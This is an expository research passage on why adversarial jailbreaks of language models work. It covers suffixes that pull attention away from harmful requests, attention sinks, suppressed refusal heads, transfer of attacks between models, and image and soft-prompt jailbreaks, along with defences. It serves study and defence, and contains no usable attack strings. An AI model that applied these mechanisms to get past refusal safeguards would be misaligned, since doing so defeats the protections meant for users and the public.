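The push has to reach the template tokens from somewhere else in the text, and in a transformer, the design that these language models use, information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in proportion:

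output at token i = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), where the weights a(i, j) sum to 1

Here v(j) is the information the head takes from token j. Because the weights have a fixed total, any attention a suffix gains reduces the attention on other tokens.

Suppose the information an attention head takes from a harmful request adds 8 units along the refusal direction before weighting, and the rest of the prompt adds nothing. If the last template token gives the request a weight of 0.75, the head contributes 0.75 × 8 = 6 units towards refusal. A suffix that receives a weight of 0.6 and reduces the other weights in proportion lowers the request's weight to 0.3 and the head's contribution to 2.4, even if the suffix tokens add nothing along the refusal direction. If they add −3 units before weighting, the contribution falls to 2.4 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

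A suffix can weaken refusal by displacing the request, by opposing refusal, or both. Displacement helps explain why one suffix works on many requests, since it lowers the weight of whatever request comes before the suffix. A suffix that displaces the request could also work without containing any sign of compliance.

Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal in Qwen-1.8B-Chat normally attended to the request. With the jailbreak suffix added, these heads attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

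Ben-Tov and colleagues studied why some suffixes are more universal than others. They found that a suffix relies on information flowing from it to the final template tokens, which come just before the reply.

Researchers can check whether such a flow matters by interrupting it, but an interruption can restore refusal for uninteresting reasons. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply. Replacing the representation at one token with the average for harmless text restored refusal completely. Harmless text can hardly have supplied a missing warning, so the replacement worked by disrupting the attack. In a more careful test, blocking early attention to the attacker's text raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while blocking a comparable amount of attention elsewhere gave a refusal rate of 1%.

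Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how strongly the flow from the suffix dominates the model's processing of the prompt. They found that it dominated to an unusual degree, and more so for more universal suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the attack's success by countering this mechanism, with little loss in the model's usefulness. *Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes a related defence that sharpens the model's attention to keep more of it on the unsafe request. It reports that several kinds of jailbreak draw attention away from that request, so the effect is not limited to suffixes.

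### Attention sinks

One explanation for why a meaningless string attracts so much attention is based on attention sinks, a general property of transformers. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. The usual example is the first token of a text, but punctuation and template tokens can also be sinks. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, so the head places the surplus on a few tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in language models of all sizes and traced them to pretraining.

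*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix tokens tend to become sinks too. Over successive layers, these sinks gradually shift the representation away from the refusal direction. Reducing their influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and the pattern held across several models and types of suffix attack. The sinks attract attention, and the information they pass on produces the push that Ball and colleagues measured.

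A suffix might attract attention through a quirk of the model's design but affect refusal through a learned feature. Sinks arise because heads must place unused attention somewhere, so whatever makes a token a sink need not predict anything about the answer. In this respect, sinks resemble the grid pattern that fooled a vision transformer by following the borders between its patches. But what a sink adds along the refusal direction could come from something the model learned about text, such as the link between lists and compliant answers.

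### What the attack leaves intact

A suffix could stop a model from recognising that a request is harmful, or it could stop that recognition from leading to refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found evidence for the second. They collected pairs in which a model refused a harmful request but answered the same request after an attack. Roughly 10,000 attacks yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured how much each attention head in the early and middle layers contributed to the refusal direction on harmless requests, harmful requests and successful attacks.

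| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, and attacks suppress them | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, and attacks barely change them | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, and attacks strengthen them | 17 | 19 |
| Harmful requests answered after suppressing 8 heads of the first kind | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Harmful requests answered after suppressing about 20 random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

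The suppressed heads were mostly in the first few layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in the middle. Artificially suppressing just eight of the vulnerable heads made the models answer most harmful requests without any attack text. Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real attack works this way, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that different attacks weaken different heads in Llama-2.

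To find what suppressed these heads, Yin and colleagues separated the contribution of the request from that of the attack text. The request contributed about equally to the suppressed and strengthened heads. The difference came from the attack text, which lowered the typical suppressed head by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the typical strengthened head by about the same amount. Since these figures are relative to harmless requests, attack text seems to oppose refusal in the vulnerable heads as well as take attention from the request.

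But if the strengthened heads' extra activity comes from the attack text, they may be responding partly to the attack itself, which complicates the claim that they still recognise harm. Researchers could test this directly by adding the same attack text to harmless requests and checking whether the heads respond just as strongly. The heads that attacks barely changed are more numerous and provide better evidence that recognition survives.

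The surviving signal is weaker than the original but still useful. Under successful attacks, average activity in the middle-layer heads was 44% lower than for the plain harmful requests on Llama-2, and 28% lower on Llama-3. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses the activity of many parts of the model that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. They scored how well it separated the two on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both missed harmful requests and false alarms. On the SALAD-Bench collection of attacks, Gemma-2B's own refusals scored 0.270, while the detector using its activity scored 0.976. Averaged over ten collections, the detector scored 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above the best specialised safety model in the comparison, at 0.880, but only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B.

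Other studies agree that recognising harm and refusing are separate, but disagree about how much recognition survives an attack. *Minionese* describes experiments that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a different refusal direction in the template that follows. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the layer where they differed most. One attack it studied lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while another lowered both. In some successful attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to stop it.

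By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's representation of a request as harmful. The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different attacks and partly because they measured different places in the model. There is little evidence about suffixes alone, because Yin and colleagues pooled them with several other kinds of jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, although their own suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Many suffixes probably leave the representation of harmfulness partly intact, but jailbreaks in general do not always do so.

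### A robust feature with a brittle link

Recognition of harm would then be what Ilyas and colleagues call a robustly useful feature, because it predicts which requests the model should refuse even under attack. The refusal signal at the template tokens would be useful but non-robust, because it predicts this well on ordinary requests but fails when an attacker adds a suffix.

The invented example of the spot and the background pixels has the same structure. The attack left the spot almost unchanged but reversed the background, and the background outweighed the spot. In that example, however, the model learned to use the background because it improved accuracy on unaltered images. Nobody has shown that the brittle refusal signal similarly improves a language model's decisions. Safety fine-tuning may have produced that signal simply because changing the first few words of the reply was the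 easiest way to satisfy the training objective.

If so, the weakness comes less from the data than Ilyas and colleagues' account would suggest. The model already recognises harmful requests fairly robustly, but fine-tuning has connected that recognition poorly to its behaviour. Qi and colleagues' experiment fits this reading, because suffixes became much less effective after training on extra examples that mainly taught the model to refuse partway through an answer, not to recognise new kinds of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the model's safety assessment was easiest to read at the template tokens that open its turn. When the researchers inserted these tokens partway through a harmful answer, the signal became clearer the longer the answer had gone on. A defence can use that signal to stop an answer that has already begun.

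Almost any signal that a model relies on and an attack can reverse meets the formal definition of a non-robust feature, so calling the refusal signal one does not establish what a suffix contains. Nakkiran raised a similar objection about images. The harder question is whether the suffix supplies something that ordinary harmless requests also contain. Arditi and colleagues found that a harmful request with a suffix looks like a harmless one along the refusal direction. This could be because the suffix contains signs of harmlessness, or because information about harm never reached the template tokens. Comparing suffixed requests with harmless ones in directions other than refusal would help tell these explanations apart, and so would the learnability test.

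### Where the likeness to images ends

A universal image perturbation can dominate a classifier's scores so thoroughly that the image acts like background noise. A universal suffix can similarly dominate the representations that determine whether a language model refuses. Both attacks supply a signal that depends little on the particular input, which helps explain why they work on so many inputs.

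However, a suffix dominates the input more selectively than an image perturbation does. Once a perturbation makes a network label an image "sea lion", the original picture hardly affects the output. A successful jailbreak still has to answer the request, so the model must keep using the request's content. The suffix overrides the request's influence on whether the model refuses, but the tokens of the answer can still attend to the request directly.

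A universal image perturbation adds a small amount to each pixel and leaves the picture underneath almost unchanged, so it has to outweigh the image's own evidence. A suffix instead adds separate tokens that compete with the request for a fixed total of attention, so it can reduce the request's influence directly. The chat template makes this easier by placing the same few tokens just before every reply, where much of the information about refusal collects. Image classifiers have no equivalent template.

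A language model learns to refuse late in training, when it can already continue harmful text. A suffix may therefore succeed just by blocking evidence for refusal, without supplying any feature of a compliant answer. A targeted image perturbation can't succeed this way, because an image network learns to distinguish its classes throughout training, and the perturbation has to provide evidence for one of them.

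## Why do attacks carry over from one model to another?

Attacks transfer between image classifiers at least partly because separately trained classifiers learn the same brittle patterns. If the same is true of language models, models that have learned similar things should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They often are, but this may also be because the model the jailbreak carries over to is easy to jailbreak, or because one model was trained on the other's answers.

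Two models may respond to the same patterns in text even if they encode text in different internal coordinates. This matters because some attacks work through text, while others act directly on a model's internal vectors.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies, few of which used machine-found suffixes, to make 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so a single answer would have been an unreliable measure of the prompt's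 effect.

To measure similarity, they recorded each model's representations of 10,000 harmless prompts at a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations. If G is the set of links from prompts to their nearest neighbours in one model, and G′ is the same for another model, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This is the number of links the models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one model. An invented example with four prompts, each with one neighbour, shows how it works.

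| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Song about snow | Song about snow |
| Song about snow | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |

Three of the five different links appear in both models, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the real experiment, two unrelated models would score about 0.005 by chance, and few pairs scored above 0.5. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on how the models refuse.

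For each pair, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. They counted a prompt as successful if the best of its ten answers scored at least 0.5. Prediction was good for every highly similar pair and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity can't be the only reason that models share jailbreaks.

The 20 models form 380 pairs if each direction of transfer counts separately. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Models from one family tend to share much of the same training data, tokeniser and fine-tuning, any of which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same prompts. In a related result, *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a starting model's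 representations predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer to models fine-tuned from it.

Angell and colleagues' measure also concerns which jailbreaks work, not how many. If a model resisted 99% of the prompts, and the other 1% were the ones that worked best on another model, the results on that other model would perfectly predict which prompts succeed, even though almost none transferred.

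### Learning from another model's harmless answers

To test whether the correlation between similarity and transfer is causal, Angell and colleagues tried to change how similar two models were. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone can weaken refusal. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

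With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of the 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that worked well on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher. This was true of both the fixed collection of jailbreaks and the suffixes that Angell and colleagues fitted to the student.

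This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed one of the models and transfer increased. But a student that imitates a teacher also picks up its style, such as how it opens an answer or when it writes a list, and style can affect whether a model refuses. The experiment therefore shows that training on a model's harmless answers can make jailbreaks for that model easier to find, but not that the change in representations is the reason. It also makes the mundane explanation for the early results on GPT-3.5 more plausible, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies in much the same way.

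The extra refusals could also explain the increase in transfer. The teacher did not change, so average success on it could rise only because different jailbreaks now counted as strong on the student. If the refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still work on it, and those would tend to work on any model. Angell and colleagues compared each student with the same model before training. It would be more informative to compare it with a second student trained on the same refusals but on a third model's harmless answers. If imitation matters, jailbreaks that are strong on this second student should transfer less well to the original teacher.

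### When the target is hard to attack

Meade, Patel and Reddy found much less transfer in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of their 2024 study. They measured how much adding a suffix increased the share of harmful answers. For suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, the average increase was close to zero on all six models with preference-based training (two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families), where a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Some of the suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, which had only supervised safety fine-tuning. Two other automated attacks, one of which produces readable text, transferred just as unreliably.

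Two models may share a weakness even if an attack fails to carry over from one to the other. Suppose both models refuse because of the same feature, and a suffix weakens that feature by 3 units in each. If one model stops refusing after a loss of 2 units and the other after a loss of 5, the suffix will work on the first model but fail on the second.

The results for Llama-2 fit this possibility. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on the 13-billion-parameter version raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Since these suffixes hardly worked on the model they were made for, their failure on the 7-billion version is weak evidence about whether the two models share features. Suffixes built on the 7-billion version also failed on the 13-billion version, but that could be because the larger model is resistant.

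In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) show more fully how much transfer depends on the target model. They fitted suffixes to individual harmful requests on each of 19 models, then tried them on the others. The table shows a selection of their results, as the percentage of requests each target answered. Zephyr and NeuralChat belong to the same family as Mistral.

| Suffixes from | Mistral | NeuralChat | Zephyr | Vicuna | Llama-3-8B |
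|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 69 | 72 | 56 | 17 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34 | 72 | 67 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27 | 73 | 50 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen | 36 | 69 | 67 | 25 | 1 |

Success rates depended much more on the model being attacked than on the model the suffixes came from. NeuralChat answered between 60% and 82% of requests whichever model the suffixes came from, while Llama-3 never answered more than 1%. Suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 67% of requests to Zephyr but only 23% of requests to Llama-2 itself.

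These rates also include requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, so some of the apparent transfer to weak models may not be transfer. For example, Wertheizer and colleagues recorded success rates of 34% to 78% on a Starling model for suffixes from other models, but Meade and colleagues, who subtracted the answers given without a suffix, found almost no effect on two Starling models. The studies also used different suffixes and judges, so subtraction may not explain the whole difference.

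### Does similarity predict transfer within a family?

Wertheizer and colleagues argue that shared geometry matters for transfer. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models pattern the similarities among the same inputs and is unchanged by rotating all of a model's representations. Among models of the same family, the rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91, on a scale from −1 to +1. Between models of different families it was −0.34, so more similar models had a slight tendency to share fewer attacks.

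The strong correlation within families comes from 26 pairs, after Wertheizer and colleagues excluded one model whose suffixes worked much better on related models than theirs did on it. With that model included, the correlation was +0.78. The strong correlation may also reflect differences between families more than the effect of similarity. Of the 26 pairs, 15 belong to the Mistral family, whose models have almost identical representations and are mostly easy to attack. In their results, the success rate averaged over both directions is at least 29% for every Mistral pair and at most 19% for every other pair. The correlation over all 26 pairs would therefore be strongly positive even if similarity made no difference within any single family.

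### Pushing representations apart

A more direct test would be to change a model's representations and check whether attacks from other models stop working. AnchorRep, the defence that Wertheizer and colleagues proposed, changes them by fine-tuning a model so that its representations of harmful requests become less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of another model, the "anchor". Other parts of the training objective strengthen the link between harmful requests and refusal, and are meant to preserve normal answers to harmless requests. The training used 30 harmful requests and no attacks.

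On Mistral, the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to about 1%. Results for the other four defended models are less informative because transferred attacks had succeeded on only about 2% to 5% of requests before the defence. The next table shows results on Mistral when the researchers varied only the weight in the objective on pushing representations apart. The last column gives the change in the share of acceptable but sensitive-looking requests that the model refused.

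| Weight on pushing apart | Similarity to anchor on harmful requests | Success of transferred suffixes | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.541 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen version) | 0.277 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Attacks stopped transferring even when training didn't push the representations apart, apparently because the rest of the training made the model refuse much more. The versions most similar to the anchor also had the lowest transfer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that shared geometry caused the transfer. Pushing the representations apart at the chosen strength is still useful for a defence because it helped keep over-refusal low.

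The defence also blocked attacks that were not transferred from other models. Suffixes fitted to the undefended Mistral succeeded on 77% of requests before the defence and 2% after it. New suffixes fitted to the defended model succeeded 36 percentage points less often than suffixes fitted to the original. The defence therefore seems to have made Mistral harder to attack in general. If it had only removed what Mistral shares with other models, attacks made specifically for the defended version should have kept working.

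The defence also made suffixes less universal. Before it, suffixes that the researchers had fitted to one request on Mistral also worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, with little variation by subject. Afterwards, the rate was 1.8%. This fits the evidence that suffixes act on something common to many harmful requests. The defence weakened whatever that is, but other models may not share it.

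### Images that jailbreak language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so an attacker can try to jailbreak one with an image instead of text. They are a useful middle case between image classifiers and language models because the attack is made of pixels but targets a language model's refusals.

The models in the main experiments have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a connector converts these into vectors that a language model can take in, and the language model reads them alongside the user's text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised whole images, letting each pixel take any value, rather than making small perturbations to a photograph.

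Each image jailbroke the model it was made for and worked on requests not used to make it, so the images were universal. But they had almost no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or language model. Images made to work on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on every other model.

Every model could be jailbroken by an image optimized against it, and about as quickly whether or not its language model had been through safety fine-tuning. The models were all vulnerable, but in different ways, so the difficulty of attacking the target cannot explain why the images failed to transfer.

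Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer only between nearly identical models. They trained several models from identical starting points, giving some of them extra data, and used a judge model to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image made for one of these models raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training also made a model less vulnerable to an image made for an earlier version of it. An image made after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Transfer was strong when one image was made to work on eight models that were all very similar to the target.

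Attacks did not always transfer, even between models with an identical starting point. Images made for a model whose connector and language model were trained together from the beginning had no effect on a matching model whose connector was first trained by itself. This suggests that the way the connector passes images to the language model matters for transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give an attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has roughly 10^100 possible values, but an image of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search may easily find an image that fits the quirks of one model, or even of eight. This probably contributes to the failure to transfer, but it can't fully explain it, because image classifiers also take large numbers of pixels and attacks on them do transfer.

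### Why a shared function is not enough

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by where an attack acts. An attack on data that two models read in the same way can transfer, they argue, but an attack on a model's internal representations will usually fail elsewhere unless the two models use matching coordinates. Their proof starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and then takes a weighted sum:

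f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses a transformed version of the same representation and changes its weights to compensate. If Q is an invertible matrix, then

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw

f′(x) = w′ · φ′(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks always give the same output for the same input, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if the attacker instead adds a vector d to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd), which may be completely different.

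In an invented two-dimensional example, the first network has φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), so its output is 2. The second network has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, φ′(x) = (−1, 2) and w′ = (0, 1), so its output is also 2. Adding d = (−3, 0) to φ(x) changes the first output to −1, which flips a label that depends on the sign. Adding d to φ′(x) leaves the second output at 2, because w′ gives the first coordinate zero weight.

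To find out what happens on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the most harmful d points along w, and the share of the harm that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this share is usually tiny. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

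√(2 / (πH))

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have representations of 4,096 dimensions. For H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%. This overstates the expected harm, which is zero because the change is equally likely to go in either direction. The chance that the change in the second network is at least 10% as large as the harm to the first, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

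### Attacks on text and attacks on vectors

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they tested the idea on several kinds of model. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Universal perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they were not made for. Universal perturbations of an internal layer hardly transferred, except occasionally at the first layer, where the classifiers' representations may not have diverged much.

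The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which attack the vectors directly. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model almost never worked on a separately developed model whose vectors had the same number of dimensions. But soft prompts did transfer well among 13 versions of one small Llama-3 model, all fine-tuned from the same starting point. These results are less certain than those for images, because success varied widely between repeated attempts even on the model under attack.

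Gupta and colleagues then compared how the models encoded the same ordinary text. The average cosine between two models' representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models. Yet some separately developed pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99. Two models can therefore organise text in almost the same way while using completely different coordinates, and the transfer of soft prompts depended on the coordinates.

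The same contrast appeared in vision-language models, where text jailbreaks could transfer between models of the kind on which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues fitted text suffixes to pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, then tested each suffix on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were often higher on models that shared a language model with the original pair. The choice of vision encoder made little difference.

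An attack that instead optimised the connector's output vectors did transfer to other models. This supports the idea that connectors block the transfer of image jailbreaks. Each connector converts images in its own way, so an image tuned to one connector gives the language model different vectors when it passes through another.

Gupta and colleagues describe images as acting like changes to a language model's representations, but the proof alone does not establish this. Images are inputs to a vision-language model, just as text is, so image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between two models that gave the same output for every combination of image and text, even if their connectors differed. The failures to transfer show that the models respond differently to these images, so they compute different functions, even when they behave similarly on ordinary photographs.

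One possible reason is that training teaches models what photographs show, but does little to make the same pixels lead different models to answer a harmful request. Single perturbations that mislead CLIP encoders carry over to tasks such as captioning, so image attacks can transfer when they change what a model recognizes in a picture. Image jailbreaks look more like the perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool one network and no others, and so more like bugs than shared features, although transfer alone can't settle which they are.

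Some earlier image attacks on vision-language models did transfer, but Gupta and colleagues note that these differed from the ones that failed. Some used content with a readable meaning, some aimed to produce toxic text in general instead of answers to harmful requests, and others aimed to produce one particular output instead of working on many requests. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

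### Shared patterns or shared coordinates?

Soft prompts transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model but not between separately developed models, which favours the explanation that attacks transfer when models share coordinates. The partial transfer of images between versions of the same vision-language model also supports this explanation. But it covers only attacks that depend on a model's internal vectors. Text suffixes sometimes transfer between models from different developers, whose coordinates have almost nothing in common, so suffixes must rely on something else.

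Such models do respond to text in similar ways, as they would if they had learned the same features from their data. But attacks could also transfer because most language models have the same basic design. For example, their attention layers put excess weight on a few tokens, and a suffix that exploits this could transfer without containing any pattern that predicts compliance.

The link that Angell and colleagues found between similarity and transfer does not distinguish between these explanations. Their similarity measure ignores rotation, so it would give a perfect score to the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof. A high score might mean that two models learned the same features from similar data, that they have the same design and training procedure, or that one learned from the other. The student-teacher experiment rules out pure coincidence, but style, representations or the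 mix of jailbreaks could have been responsible. The fall in transfer under AnchorRep is even harder to attribute to one cause, since the defence works without separating the representations.

A better test would keep the model design and training procedure fixed and change only one pattern in the data. Researchers could train two groups of models, one on data where lists usually go with compliant answers and one on data where they don't, using different random starting points within each group. If suffixes exploit shared data features, those that rely on lists should transfer well within the first group and poorly to the second. If suffixes exploit the design instead, they should transfer about as well to the second group as within the first.

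Lin and colleagues' stray-space experiment is a small version of this test. A single pattern in the fine-tuning data largely determined whether two otherwise identical copies of Vicuna shared a weakness. However, the attack was much simpler than an adversarial suffix, and the copies had the same pretraining.

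## Does packing many features into few dimensions explain both?

Brittle patterns in the data may cause both universal perturbations and universal jailbreaks. Another possible common cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing one also changes the values the network computes for others.

Packing many features into few dimensions is useful in both kinds of model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that ResNet-18 scores ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a representation of 512 numbers, while Llama-3-8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096. The packed features overlap, but this usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one input, so few interfere at the same time.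 An attacker, however, can choose a combination of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores the evidence for three classes in a layer with two dimensions, and gives each class a direction of length 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, −0.8)

If an input contains amounts a, b and c of evidence for the three classes, its representation is aA + bB + cC. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of this representation with the class's direction. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the scores mix:

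score for A = a + 0.6c

score for B = b − 0.8c

score for C = c + 0.6a − 0.8b

An input with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0 scores 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.18 for C, so the network correctly answers B. If an attacker raises c to 0.1, the scores become 0.56, 0.52 and −0.08, and the network answers A, even though the input still contains the most evidence for B. With a third dimension, C could have its own axis, and raising c would not change the scores for A and B.

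Raising c by one unit moves the gap between A and B by 1.4, while raising a or lowering b by one unit moves it by 1. The best attack of a given length therefore changes a, b and c in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.4. It changes c the most, even though C has no bearing on whether the answer should be A or B.

The same attack may fail on another network. If C is at (0.6, 0.8) in that network, raising c to 0.1 gives A a score of 0.56 and B a score of 0.68, so the answer stays B. But if the only difference between the networks is that all three directions are rotated by the same angle, the attack transfers perfectly, as in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

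### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism on small linear networks. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. The network has to pass this information through m dimensions. If W is the matrix that turns inputs into representations, and w_s and w_t are the directions by which the network scores the source and target classes, the best perturbation of a given length is proportional to

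Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacks that a standard search found had an average cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97 with this direction, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because in a linear network this is the direction of steepest change whether or not any features overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

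The formula does not depend on the particular input, so the same perturbation works for every input of the source class. This universality again comes from linearity and would exist even without overlap. Stevinson and colleagues, however, attacked each input separately.

Better evidence comes from varying the amount of packing. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the networks classified correctly under attack.

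| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder in itself, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. Even with one class per dimension, going from two classes to five lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 92.0%. Accuracy falls much more along each row, so packing probably explains most of those drops.

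When every class had its own dimension, none of Stevinson and colleagues' 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. They counted an attack as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. Without overlap, the network outputs class A only when the input contains more real evidence for A than for any other class, in which case A is the correct answer.

Another experiment tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different starting points, using three kinds of data. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the evidence for each class appeared independently, 33% when classes appeared in pairs, and 98% when the data imposed one pattern of co-occurrence on all the classes. The networks arranged their directions more similarly when the correlations were stronger. This similarity could explain transfer even if the perturbed features don't predict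 the target.

### The test on real image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed the image towards every class other than the source and target. They compared this with the pushes they would expect from the overlaps between class directions. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel:

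| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between expected and actual pushes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps shape the attacks when the layer is very narrow. But widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions, enough to give each of the ten classes its own dimension, raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. In the artificial task, the same change removed the vulnerability.

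Accuracy under attack stayed flat, while accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise rose and fell with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. The results also show that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it.

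### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

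In toy networks, changing superposition changes robustness, and the reverse is also true. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second of these on a real network. They used versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. Because nobody knows the true features of these networks, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, though adversarial training might make activations easier to rebuild for another reason.

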